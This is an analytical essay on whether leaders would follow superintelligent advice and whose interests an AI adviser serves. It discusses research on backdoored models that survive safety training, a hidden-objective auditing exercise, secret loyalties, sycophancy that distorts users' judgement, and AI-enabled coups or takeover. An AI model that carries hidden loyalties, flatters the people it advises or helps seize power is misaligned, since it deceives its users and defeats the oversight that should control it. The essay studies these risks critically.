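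The people who start this process would not need all of those technologies at first. MacAskill imagines rulers who can secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if each stage is safer than the one before. Ten stages, each twice as long as the last, would cover 10,230 years, but with a 10% chance of losing power at every stage, the rulers would have only about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, they would have about an 81% chance.

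The decisive moment might come before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may even turn out to have had this kind of early influence, if the US wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their liberal ideas. He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, with most of that third coming from things other than human extinction or AI takeover. His estimate rests partly on his view, given in *Is there anything we can do*, that an intelligence explosion has a better than one-in-three chance of starting within ten years.

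A reader of that summary doubted that early dominance could last beyond a single star system. Messages can't travel faster than light, so distant settlements couldn't communicate quickly enough to keep changing in the same direction. This is a good objection to the idea that one culture could last forever, but it is weaker against AI systems that carry identical copies of the same goals, since they wouldn't need to communicate to stay the same. Drift also wouldn't undo the original division of the stars. If one country settled every star within reach, its descendants might come to disagree about everything, but other countries would still have no stars.

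MacAskill also has an argument aimed at people who would work only on preventing AI takeover. After a takeover, the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so calling takeover a long-run disaster assumes that people can predict which kinds of civilisation will be better, and that what happens this century could decide between them. Someone who assumes this can't dismiss treaties and constitutions solely on the ground that nobody can predict or influence how good the distant future will be. They could still argue that an AI's values would differ from ours far more than any two human governments' values differ from each other. MacAskill replies that futures under human control could also vary enormously in value.

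A harder problem is that people might make a lasting mistake. If early choices do persist, so would a bad space treaty, and the diplomats negotiating in 2026 know very little about the economy they are writing rules for. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains MacAskill's essay, suggests making commitments explicitly temporary as one way to keep options open. Rules on asteroid mining could expire after 20 years, for instance, when governments should have better advice. An expiry date would be a poor idea in an agreement to share power, because the winner would only have to wait for it to expire.

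## Whether political leaders would follow AI advice

Premise 4 is that powerful people will ask for superintelligence's help and act on it. For this to happen, a leader must have access to the AI, ask it about the problem, believe the answer and act on it.

Even if aligned superintelligence existed, a health minister might leave her country without a pandemic plan. Her ministry's security rules might keep the AI off its computers. She might have the AI but use it only to draft speeches. She might ask it about pandemics and decide that it exaggerates the risk. Or she might believe it and still spend the money on hospital waiting lists, because voters notice those. A more intelligent AI would help mainly in the third case, where she doubts its answer.

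No superintelligence has yet advised a government, so the available evidence is about how officials treat good research by humans and how people treat existing AI.

### What Brazilian mayors did with good research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and have a lot of personal power over local policy. The larger experiment covered 1,818 mayors who planned to attend a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter explained that such letters had led more people to pay their taxes in several randomised trials. The letters are cheap and easy to send.

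About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. The researchers contacted the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and estimated that attending made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. In the group that received no invitation, 32% were sending them.

This is good evidence for premise 4, because leaders learned something useful and their governments changed what they did. But only 38% attended, so the invitation led only about four more municipalities in every hundred to send letters. If those who attended would otherwise have sent letters at the same rate as the uninvited group, more than half of them still sent none after hearing the evidence. Hjort and colleagues also point out that a bare recommendation might have worked just as well as the research findings. The mayors may have trusted the national association of municipalities that hosted the session,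 and a new AI adviser would not start with that trust.

The other experiment measured the beliefs of 764 officials, most of them mayors, who first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. To see the result of a real study, they could give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the US. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, on the researchers' assumptions, and they gave up more for larger studies. Most moved their guesses towards the result, but about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials clung to their prior beliefs or preferred good news, though the experiment's estimates were not precise enough to rule this out.

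In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare how policymakers, people who run aid programmes, and researchers respond to evaluation results. Participants changed their minds more when the news was good, and they took little account of confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. The policymakers began with the highest hopes for the programmes and the most certainty, although they said they knew less about them.

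The two studies reached different conclusions about good news, possibly because the researchers asked different people about different programmes. Both suggest that officials underrate uncertainty. By the researchers' rough calculations, the Brazilian officials also gave less weight to a study's size than they should have. An honest AI will often have to tell a leader that a policy will probably work but that the evidence is limited. A leader who believes the AI but ignores the warning about the evidence has misunderstood the advice.

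### Cities that ignored their own successful trials

US city governments have had even better evidence than the Brazilian mayors did. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. One trial tested a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. City staff helped to design the messages, tested them on their own residents and cleared any political obstacles before the trial began. The cities had asked for the advice and had strong reasons to believe the results.

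Starting in 2021, the researchers contacted every department and found that the cities had adopted a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%). The table sorts these trials in two ways.

| Trials | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **By result** | | |
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Positive, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 10 of 33 | 30% |
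| **By type of message** | | |
| New message | 6 of 52 | 12% |
| Change to an existing message | 14 of 21 | 67% |

A city was thus almost as likely to adopt a message that had failed as one that had clearly worked. DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners, who had expected cities to adopt 47% of the clear successes. Adoption depended far more on whether the city already sent the letter. If it did, it only had to change the wording. If the trial had introduced a new letter, the city had to set up a process for sending it, and usually didn't. On average, cities achieved only a third of the improvement that adopting every effective message would have brought.

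DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful messages. Their main answer was having the people in charge make adoption a priority. They ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful of the seven factors.

This is a problem for the deferral argument, because a superintelligent adviser would supply better evidence. However, cities adopted 38% of the messages with the largest effects and only 17% of those with the smallest. The sample is small, so that difference could be chance, but it could also mean that a very large benefit does get officials' attention. A superintelligence might design policies that work far better than a reworded letter.

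AI could also do most of the organisational work that held these cities back, by writing the new letter, sending it every month and reporting the results. Leaders would still have to give it permission and a budget, and with many more good proposals to choose from, they might have less attention for each one.

Governments also differ a great deal in how often they act on policy experiments. An earlier study listed by DellaVigna and colleagues found that the Chinese government had extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. Ministries there used these experiments to choose national policies, so they had a routine for acting on the results.

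### Following advice from a machine

In psychology experiments on advice, people usually give their own first opinion too much weight and the adviser's too little. They do this less when the stakes are high or they are very uncertain. This is encouraging, because leaders will probably turn to superintelligence for difficult and important decisions.

Early research on advice from algorithms gave mixed results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make forecasting mistakes, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) instead found that ordinary people followed advice more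 closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. But professional forecasters gave the advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

Political leaders are probably more like the professionals. They have reached the top partly by trusting their own judgement, and many of their decisions seem to be matters of judgement, where people tend to trust algorithms less. But the algorithms in these studies mostly produced a number and couldn't answer questions or respond to objections, which current AI models can do.

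People may also accept bad news more easily from a machine. *Why Humans and AI Assistants*, an article from Canada's Smith School of Business, describes research in which people were more likely to follow an unwelcome recommendation, such as advice to a landlord to lower the rent, if it came from AI. When the recommendation was welcome, people who asked for an explanation were more likely to follow a human adviser. Leaders often have trouble getting bad news from staff whose careers depend on them, so this could be an advantage of AI if the finding also holds for heads of government.

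The strongest evidence that AI can change what people do comes from research on persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations show that people acted as a result, which is the step where the American cities failed.

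Unlike a donor, who can act alone in a minute, a president who accepts an argument for a carbon tax still has to win over a legislature, party donors and the voters who will pay it. The AI could help persuade them too, but they will also hear from opponents using equally persuasive AI.

Persuasiveness is also a poor sign of good advice. In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models in conversations with almost 77,000 people in the UK. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their factual claims less accurate. A developer who used such methods could therefore get leaders to follow AI advice more often while making the advice worse.

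### How governments use AI now

Ministers have begun to ask AI for advice, but the known examples are modest. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI services for a second opinion, for instance to find out what others had done or whether he should think the complete opposite. In March 2025 New Scientist reported that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what several scientific terms meant.

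Both men had access and chose to ask. It is much harder to find out whether the answers affected any decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* focuses on government officials in Germany and Switzerland, partly because transparency laws often reveal more about them than about politicians and advisers outside government. The public therefore knows less about how AI advice affects those politicians and advisers, who include some of the people most important to premise 4.

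Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to governments using AI. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year. In a UK government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meetings, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But officials could use AI for this kind of paperwork every day without ever consulting it about policy.

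Procurement and secrecy are harder obstacles. If a ministry takes 18 months to approve an AI system, its staff will always use AI that is at least 18 months old. If progress sped up tenfold, that delay would equal about 15 years of progress at the old pace. Officials also can't put state secrets into a public chatbot, and Kristersson's office said that he didn't share sensitive information with his. A leader who asks about a military crisis without mentioning the classified reports will get advice based on public information. Governments can solve the secrecy problem by running AI on their own secure computers, but only if they set these up before the crisis.

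An AI system also needs usable records. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that policymakers want quick answers about what governments have tried before and why it succeeded or failed. Much of this information is in scattered files or in the memories of experienced staff, and Nesta warns that an AI tool built on such records might speed up the wrong decisions. A superintelligence could make better guesses from poor records, but it could not recover information that nobody wrote down.

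Distrust among leaders and the public is another obstacle. After Kristersson's remarks, Virginia Dignum, a Swedish professor of responsible AI, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Many voters may feel the same about much better AI. A prime minister who expects this reaction might avoid asking AI for advice, or ask in secret, which would make the advice harder for others to check.

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government needs to adopt AI steadily now so that it can respond to dangers from AI and avoid rushing to adopt it during a crisis. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, also warns that if the government moves too quickly, someone could exploit the systems to undermine its independence, and agencies might deploy unsafe AI. Officials who refuse to rely on AI today may therefore be right. But premise 4 requires them to change their habits,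 perhaps within a few months, once AI deserves their trust.

### Why leaders might listen more to AI

AI has advantages over human advisers and written research. Mayors had to give up part of a convention to hear about tax letters, but an AI adviser can explain the same findings whenever a mayor has a spare minute and answer questions about the mayor's own town. According to *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, a post about a competition to write better advice for governments, an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. An AI that can turn a 200-page report into a useful 15-minute conversation would remove one of the main reasons good research goes unread.

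Leaders can also ask AI as many basic questions as they like without embarrassment. Kyle could ask a chatbot for definitions that he might not have wanted to request from a room full of scientists. But New Scientist obtained his questions under freedom-of-information law, and other ministers who noticed may have become more careful about what they ask. Governments could keep such conversations confidential, as they do with some advice from officials, but the public would then know even less about what its leaders are told by AI.

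An AI adviser could also publish a record of how often its forecasts came true, which few human advisers do. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, claims that its system appears to advise grantmakers about as well as a great human forecaster. A public record of forecasts would be much better evidence than the company's judgement of its own product. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes possible tools that would give anyone an expert forecast as easily as a web search, or let them explore the likely results of different decisions. The early experiments suggest that a good record will not be enough if leaders see a few bad mistakes, but letting them adjust the forecasts might help.

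The way AI gives advice may matter too. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes that developers instruct their models to say when a decision is unusually important, ask whether the leader should involve other people, and point out options the leader has missed. The models should also disagree openly without lecturing, and hold back comments the leader would find preachy. In several scenarios tested for the note, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often went straight into detailed analysis and rarely asked whether the person was making the decision in the right way.

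These rules would probably make leaders more willing to keep asking for advice, but they also limit what the advice can achieve. In one of the note's examples, a senior OpenAI executive is about to divide computing power between teams, and the ideal AI recommends a meaningful increase for the alignment team. The executive dismisses the team's worries as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks for help justifying a minimal allocation. The AI says that many experts take the risks seriously, then suggests an honest way to explain the decision.

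It is hard to say what a better adviser should have done, because the decision belongs to the executive and an AI that refused to help might lose the executive's attention. But the alignment team gets almost nothing, even though the executive consults the adviser and receives what Forethought considers good advice.

### Leaders who fall behind

The best reply to all these doubts is that leaders who ignore AI may lose out to those who use it. A general who rejects an accurate forecast may lose a battle to one who accepts it. A finance minister who plans without AI may lose investment to a better-run country. Forethought's research note on advice similarly suggests that people who rely more on AI may be more successful and gain outsized influence. If so, the evidence about mayors and cities may soon stop applying, because it comes from a world in which leaders could ignore good advice with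 few consequences.

This pressure would be slow if it worked only by replacing leaders. Suppose 10% of leaders follow AI advice closely, and this raises their chance of winning each election from 50% to 60%. If the losers' successors have the same mix of habits as the surviving leaders, the share who follow AI advice will rise to about 12% after one election and 22% after five, which takes 20 years if elections are every four years. Pressure works much faster when leaders copy each other. A party that loses to an opponent with better AI can buy the same system without replacing its politicians. Armies and companies copy successful rivals too, so widespread use of AI by leaders seems likely well before superintelligence.

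But competition rewards advice that helps a leader win, which may differ from advice that solves the country's problems. The pressure to follow good advice is strongest when results come quickly and everyone can see who was responsible, as in an election campaign or a battle. It is much weaker for pandemic planning, because a government can do nothing for ten years and lose no votes unless a pandemic occurs.

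In another of Forethought's scenarios, a legislative aide asks an AI which health bills a US senator should support. The senator wants bills that can pass and that will be popular in her state, where her seat isn't safe. A pandemic preparedness bill does badly on both counts, though it could matter enormously. Forethought proposes that the AI first recommend bills that suit the senator, then separately mention the pandemic bill as worth considering. Electoral pressure gives her good reason to use such an AI and take its first recommendation, but almost no reason to support the pandemic bill.

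Advice that is good for the public is sometimes also useful to leaders. A president who wants to stay in office benefits from advice that prevents a recession, and so do voters. Rivals who each want to avoid a war can use the same advice to do so. Premise 4 is therefore fairly safe for problems that hurt leaders soon and personally. It is weakest for problems that harm those who can't vote leaders out, such as foreigners, future generations or, if they turn out to have interests, AI systems. The deferral argument relies on leaders handing those problems to superintelligence too.

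The same distinction affects which AI tools are worth building early. In *AI for societal decision making*, Zershaaneh introduces an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that recommends speeding up the development and adoption of such tools. One pitfall it lists is that somebody might have built the tools anyway. That is very likely for tools that help politicians win elections or companies beat competitors, because customers will pay for them, but less likely for a tool that reminds a senator about pandemics when she has asked about something else.

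## Whose interests an AI adviser serves

Premise 4, that powerful people ask for superintelligence's help and act on it, could hold and still leave the public's problems unsolved. If a president asks an AI how to stay in office after losing an election, gets excellent advice and follows it, the premise holds. But the deferral argument also requires the advice to serve the people whose problems it is supposed to solve.

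An AI's principal is the person or group whose goals it works towards. An AI may serve the wrong principal because only a few people can use it, or because somebody has built or altered it to serve their own interests. Even an AI with the right principal may just tell them what they want to hear.

### Who gets to ask

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat exclusive access to AI as a danger in its own right. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If only a few people can use such AI, they can plan better than anyone who might stop them, and their opponents have no equally good adviser to warn them.

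A small group could also gain control this way without a coup. Suppose a president has AI systems that do the work of 100,000 lawyers, while the legislature that oversees the president has 50 human lawyers. The president's office could find a legal argument for almost anything it wanted and issue new rules faster than the legislature could read them, and each step might be lawful. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes how a small group with a large AI workforce could bypass institutions as well as seize them. Nobody is close to that position now, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

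nonplus, whose essay appears in Forethought's newsletter under the name Stefan Torges, thinks company leaders acting without a head of government are a fairly unlikely threat, even though a company's own staff use a new model before anyone else. He reasons that their own government could notice the threat and act against them. He thinks the two most likely threats are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company instead of restraining it.

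If Torges is right, putting the government in charge of the best AI doesn't solve the access problem. Leicht says in *Locked Down* that governments are likely to take charge anyway. He reports that American officials are considering restricting open-source models, limiting the most advanced models to selected partners, and moving control over AI policy to intelligence agencies. He sees no malice in this and takes the security risks seriously. But he worries that if people trust the process blindly, frontier AI will end up under the control of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

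Rulers have usually had some reason to serve the public because they needed its cooperation. Dean argues in *These Parchment Barriers*, the first post on a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, that AI could remove that reason. States have always relied on people's willingness to pay taxes, as well as on the soldiers and officials whom AI could replace in a coup. If data centres also supplied the revenue, a state might need very little from its citizens. Dean works for a company that builds this technology, though he writes in his own name and considers this danger one of the largest from AI.

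One argument for premise 4 is that good advice on something like a recession serves both the president and the voters. This argument is weaker if the president no longer needs voters, soldiers or taxpayers, because an adviser that serves the president well then has much less reason to recommend policies that help them.

### Loyalties the user cannot see

A minister with full access to an AI adviser can still get advice that favours someone else. Two mild examples involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation, and the company then began publishing the chatbot's instructions. In July users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said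 it had not intended this. The model had apparently inferred that it should match the views of the company or its owner.

Users noticed both problems within days because the signs were obvious. *AI-Enabled Coups* discusses secret loyalties that would be much harder to detect. For example, the head of an AI project might make its systems appear to serve every customer while favouring the head's interests whenever it mattered. If AI systems later did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass this loyalty to models that armies and governments use.

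Even a crude bias would be hard to find in an adviser's ordinary work. Suppose a ministry often has to choose between two equally good suppliers, one of which is a business partner of the adviser's maker. An honest adviser would recommend each supplier half the time. If a biased one recommended the partner 55% of the time, an auditor would need about 780 such decisions to have an 80% chance of noticing by the usual statistical standard. At 50 decisions a year, that would take more than 15 years.

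Testers could give the AI thousands of invented cases in an afternoon instead of waiting for real ones, but this works only if the AI treats both alike. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in the text, and badly once it did. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers created it themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often anyone plants such behaviour in practice, but it does show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a hidden loyalty.

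Auditors with better access can do more. In a 2025 experiment, also at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data as well as question it, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. The result is encouraging, although the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise and nobody was trying to obstruct them. Most governments that buy an AI adviser from a company have only the fourth team's access.

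### Advice that flatters

An AI adviser can become a flatterer without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it praised almost everything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People who tried the new version before its release had mostly liked it.

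*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also describes two experiments, with 1,604 people in all, on how this flattery affects people who ask AI for advice.

In one experiment, participants imagined being in a personal conflict and read an AI's reply that either took their side or was more critical. On a seven-point scale, replies that took their side made people about 2.1 points surer that they were in the right and about 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI, and the effects were smaller, at about 1.0 and 0.5 points.

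People also preferred the flattery. In the first experiment, they rated flattering replies about 0.6 points higher in quality and trusted the AI more. Flattery raised their willingness to use the AI again by about 0.8 points when it wrote in a machine-like style, but only by about 0.2 when it wrote more like a human. Flattery made people almost as sure of themselves in the human-like style as in the machine-like one. A dry official tone would therefore probably not protect a minister from a flattering adviser.

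These experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately after a short exchange, and a quarrel with a friend is very different from a decision about a war. A 2025 study by the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues examined political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the others highly biased, so they were worst at noticing bias that favored their own views.

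The agreeable chatbots changed opinions mainly by presenting facts that favoured one side. An adviser can do this without saying anything false. Suppose a president thinks an invasion has a 50% chance of success. The AI knows ten facts, five that would each double the odds of success and five that would each halve them. If the president hears all ten, the estimate should stay at 50%. If the president hears only the five encouraging facts and thinks they are a fair selection, the estimate will rise to about 97%, or odds of 32 to 1.

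A president who knew that the AI flattered might still be misled by it. In a 2026 computer simulation, Kartik Chandra and colleagues found that talking to a flattering chatbot could make even a perfectly rational user confident of something false. This could happen even if the chatbot never lied and the user knew it might be flattering them. The simulation leaves out much of how people reason, including their ability to ask someone else.

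Powerful people may have few others to ask for advice. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one* compares a person with unlimited power to a three-year-old whose whims everyone has to follow. The essay suggests that the AI could improve such a person by pointing out when they contradict what they said yesterday, and might even persuade them to look after everybody else. But the person would need a small enough ego to put up with this, and could replace the AI with one that agreed with them.

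### When better obedience makes things worse

A defender of the deferral argument could reply that flattery and hidden loyalties are alignment failures, so solving alignment would remove them. This is partly right. A leader who wants the truth would get less flattery from an AI that reliably did what the leader wanted. Better methods for checking what an AI is trying to do would also make hidden loyalties easier to find.

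Intent alignment makes an AI serve its principal more faithfully, whoever that is. Alignment research could therefore help someone who builds a secretly loyal AI make that loyalty reliable. A leader who wants praise may get more of it from an AI that is better at working out what its user wants.

Unreliable helpers protect others when the person or group they serve means harm. If a plan to seize power has 20 steps that must all succeed, an AI that carries out each step correctly 95% of the time will complete the plan about 36% of the time. If better alignment and greater ability raise its success rate on each step to 99.9%, it will complete the plan about 98% of the time. Human helpers have also made such plans fail by refusing, leaking or changing sides.

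Plotters also have to worry that the AI will keep the power for itself. A participant in a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that if AI took over a country for someone and then handed the power back, that would be evidence that alignment was working. The same participant thought a human coup would also make an AI takeover more likely, because plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other humans to control it at the same time. So weak alignment gives sensible plotters a reason to hold back, and solving alignment removes it.

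Alignment research still makes sense, because reckless plotters might go ahead with a badly aligned AI and lose control of it, as would everyone else. But better alignment makes it more important to decide who gives the AI orders. An AI that faithfully follows orders would be far more valuable to a well-run parliament than an unreliable one, but it would also do far more damage under a dictator.

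### Rules, audits and wider access

The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* include rules for the legitimate use of AI, audits to check whether systems follow them, openness about what the systems can do, and shared access.

Published rules help because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. Anthropic's principles for its model Claude, published in January 2026, say that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the principles cover only general-purpose models, and the company also trains specialised ones. An army is more likely to want a specialised model, and outsiders are less likely to see how that model behaves.

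Rules also have to survive pressure from powerful customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call this dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A company can keep its rules in such a dispute, but the government can look for a supplier with looser ones. Legal limits would bind every supplier and the officials who buy from them.

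The experiment with four teams suggests that auditors need more than a company's permission to question its model. They would need to study the model itself and its training data, and to check that the version they examined is the one the government uses. Companies have reason to resist, because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. The White House accord provides for an outside auditor, but no court can make a company cooperate with one.

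In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many parties should keep access to the most advanced AI, both within and between countries. If a legislature, the courts and opposition parties have advisers as good as the president's, they can check the president's legal arguments and notice dangerous plans. Someone who suspects that one company's adviser is biased can ask another's. Wide access would also help if an AI flatters a leader, since the leader's critics could ask an AI the same question without revealing which answer they hoped for.

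*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues against giving many people access. The more people have AI that can invent weapons, the more likely it is that one of them will use it for mass destruction, and nobody can prepare for every new kind of attack. Preventing such attacks might require watching everyone, which would give the watchers the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent. The essay also argues that shared AI is unlikely to be both strong enough to balance the leading systems and too weak to be dangerous. Unlike a gun, which gives its owner a fixed amount of power, AI could be used to build something stronger.

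The strength of this objection depends on how many people get access. Suppose each holder has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The yearly chance that at least one of them does so is about 2% with 20 holders, and it is almost certain with 10,000. A few dozen institutions might be enough to check a president or a company, so the objection is strong against giving everyone the full abilities and much weaker against giving them to several parts of government and a few independent bodies. But a 2% risk each year is still very high, so the case for sharing depends on those institutions being far safer than the example assumes.

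Developers can also share an AI's advice while withholding some of its abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. A parliamentary committee needs help with law, budgets and forecasts, but has little use for help designing viruses. Strategic skill is harder to restrict, because the skill that would let a committee recognise a plan for a coup would also help someone write one. The committee could still learn a great deal from a restricted adviser, particularly if the president's staff had to use the same one.

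Leicht wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it, which is probably the most realistic aim if governments are going to restrict the best models anyway. Much would depend on who chooses the trusted users. If the president's office draws up the list, it can leave out the people most likely to object and give plausible security reasons for doing so. A law could instead guarantee that the legislature, the courts and the main opposition party have access, so that taking it away from any of them would need a public vote.

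## Disagreements about values that knowledge may not settle

Suppose a law gives the legislature, the courts and the opposition the same honest AI adviser as the president, and all of them listen to it. They would probably stop arguing about what a policy will do, but they might still disagree about whether they want it. In that case, Premise 5, that the only remaining questions are ones advice can answer, would be false.

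### What people disagree about

A dispute can rest on missing facts, unclear concepts, or values that would still differ if both sides knew everything relevant. Take two ministers who argue about whether a wealth tax is fair. If one expects the tax to pay for schools and the other expects it to make the rich leave the country, they disagree about a fact, and a good enough forecast would settle the matter. If one uses "fair" to mean that people have similar incomes and the other uses it to mean that people keep what they earn, they are talking about different things. An adviser could point this out, and they might find that they don't really disagree. But they might also find that one of them would give up some growth to make incomes more similar and the other would not, and no forecast can show which of them should give way.

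We can test whether a dispute is about values by asking whether it would continue if both sides knew all the facts and used their words in the same way. Nobody can run that test properly today. This is a modest reason to wait, because a superintelligence could run it and might find that fewer disputes are about values than people expect.

### Digital minds, space and future people

People already disagree about whether AI systems deserve legal protection. Researchers don't know what happens inside a system when it reports distress, though a superintelligence could probably find out. People also learned to use words such as "pain" for humans and animals, and philosophers disagree about whether there is always a definite answer when someone applies them to a machine. Even if a superintelligence resolved both problems, and everyone agreed that a certain kind of AI system could suffer about as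 much as a pig, people would still have to decide how much that suffering matters, just as people who agree that pigs suffer still differ over whether to eat them.

Voting rights would be even harder. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters, and a company there runs 60 million copies of an AI system. Everyone agrees that each copy's interests matter as much as a person's. If each copy has a vote, the copies win any election in which they vote together, and the company can add voters by starting more copies. If all the copies share one vote, 60 million beings have as much political power as one person. A superintelligence could predict the effects of either rule or invent a better one, but people might still disagree about how far to protect the existing voters at the expense of the new ones.

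People could agree on how much there is in space, how fast anyone can reach it and what it would be worth, and still disagree about who should get it because their values differ. For example, the US would get about 4% of the galaxies if every living person had an equal share, about 25% if shares followed income, and about 0.5% if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an equal share. This arithmetic is easy, and doing it better doesn't help people choose a rule.

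If people put off the choice, someone may make it by force. Researchers writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in October 2026 estimated that trying to shut rivals out of space by shooting down their rockets would cost a country roughly $150 billion to $390 billion. They thought the first country to build up industry in space would very likely gain a big lead that others could still make up. They put the chance that a lock-out would let it dominate everyone else at about 5%.

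The dispute over how to weigh the number of future people against their quality of life depends least on missing facts. Suppose people can use a region of space to support either 10 billion people whose lives rate 80 on a scale of wellbeing, or 100 billion whose lives rate 10, where zero means a life no better than no life at all. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing will choose the larger population, because its total is 1,000 billion and the smaller one's is 800 billion. Someone who wants the highest average will choose the smaller population, even though both people agree on every number.

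Each rule has results that most people reject. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that maximising the total favours a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living over one whose lives are excellent. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Maximising the average implies that if everyone alive were in agony, it would be an improvement to create one more person in slightly less agony.

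The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no way of ranking populations can meet a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny. If his proof is sound, a superintelligence can't find a ranking that meets them all. It could explain what people would lose by dropping each condition, or argue that one of them is mistaken, but people would have to be willing to give one up.

### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

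Whether advice could settle such disputes depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Moral realists think some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. Anti-realists deny this.

If realists are correct, the question about population sizes may have a right answer, and a superintelligence might find it. For that to settle the disagreement, AI would have to become good at philosophy in time, and people would have to accept an answer they might be unable to check. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

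People would then have to act on the answer. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, imagines an AI that tells him the moral truth requires replacing everything he holds dear with supercomputers running quadrillions of extremely happy beings. Most people would probably think the AI had made a mistake. Some might believe it and still refuse, because knowing what is right doesn't always make people want to do it. For Torges, learning the truth would be enough only if moral truths exist and anyone who grasps one feels an overwhelming motive to act on it. The persistence of factory farming suggests that most people don't feel such a motive.

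If anti-realists are right, there is no correct answer about values for a superintelligence to find. It can only work out what particular people would endorse after reflection, which could still be very useful to them. But someone who spends 20 years reading philosophy may come to value different things than if they had spent those years meditating or raising children. Torges argues that no way of reflecting has special authority over the others. An AI could combine the results, but somebody would have to choose how. Two people who reflect in the same way might also end up with very different values because of where they started.

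Premise 5 is therefore safest if there are moral truths that also motivate everyone who learns them. On every other view, people still have something to do after the AI has given its advice, and in a dispute between groups, that remaining work may be the whole difficulty.

### What everyone would want if they knew more

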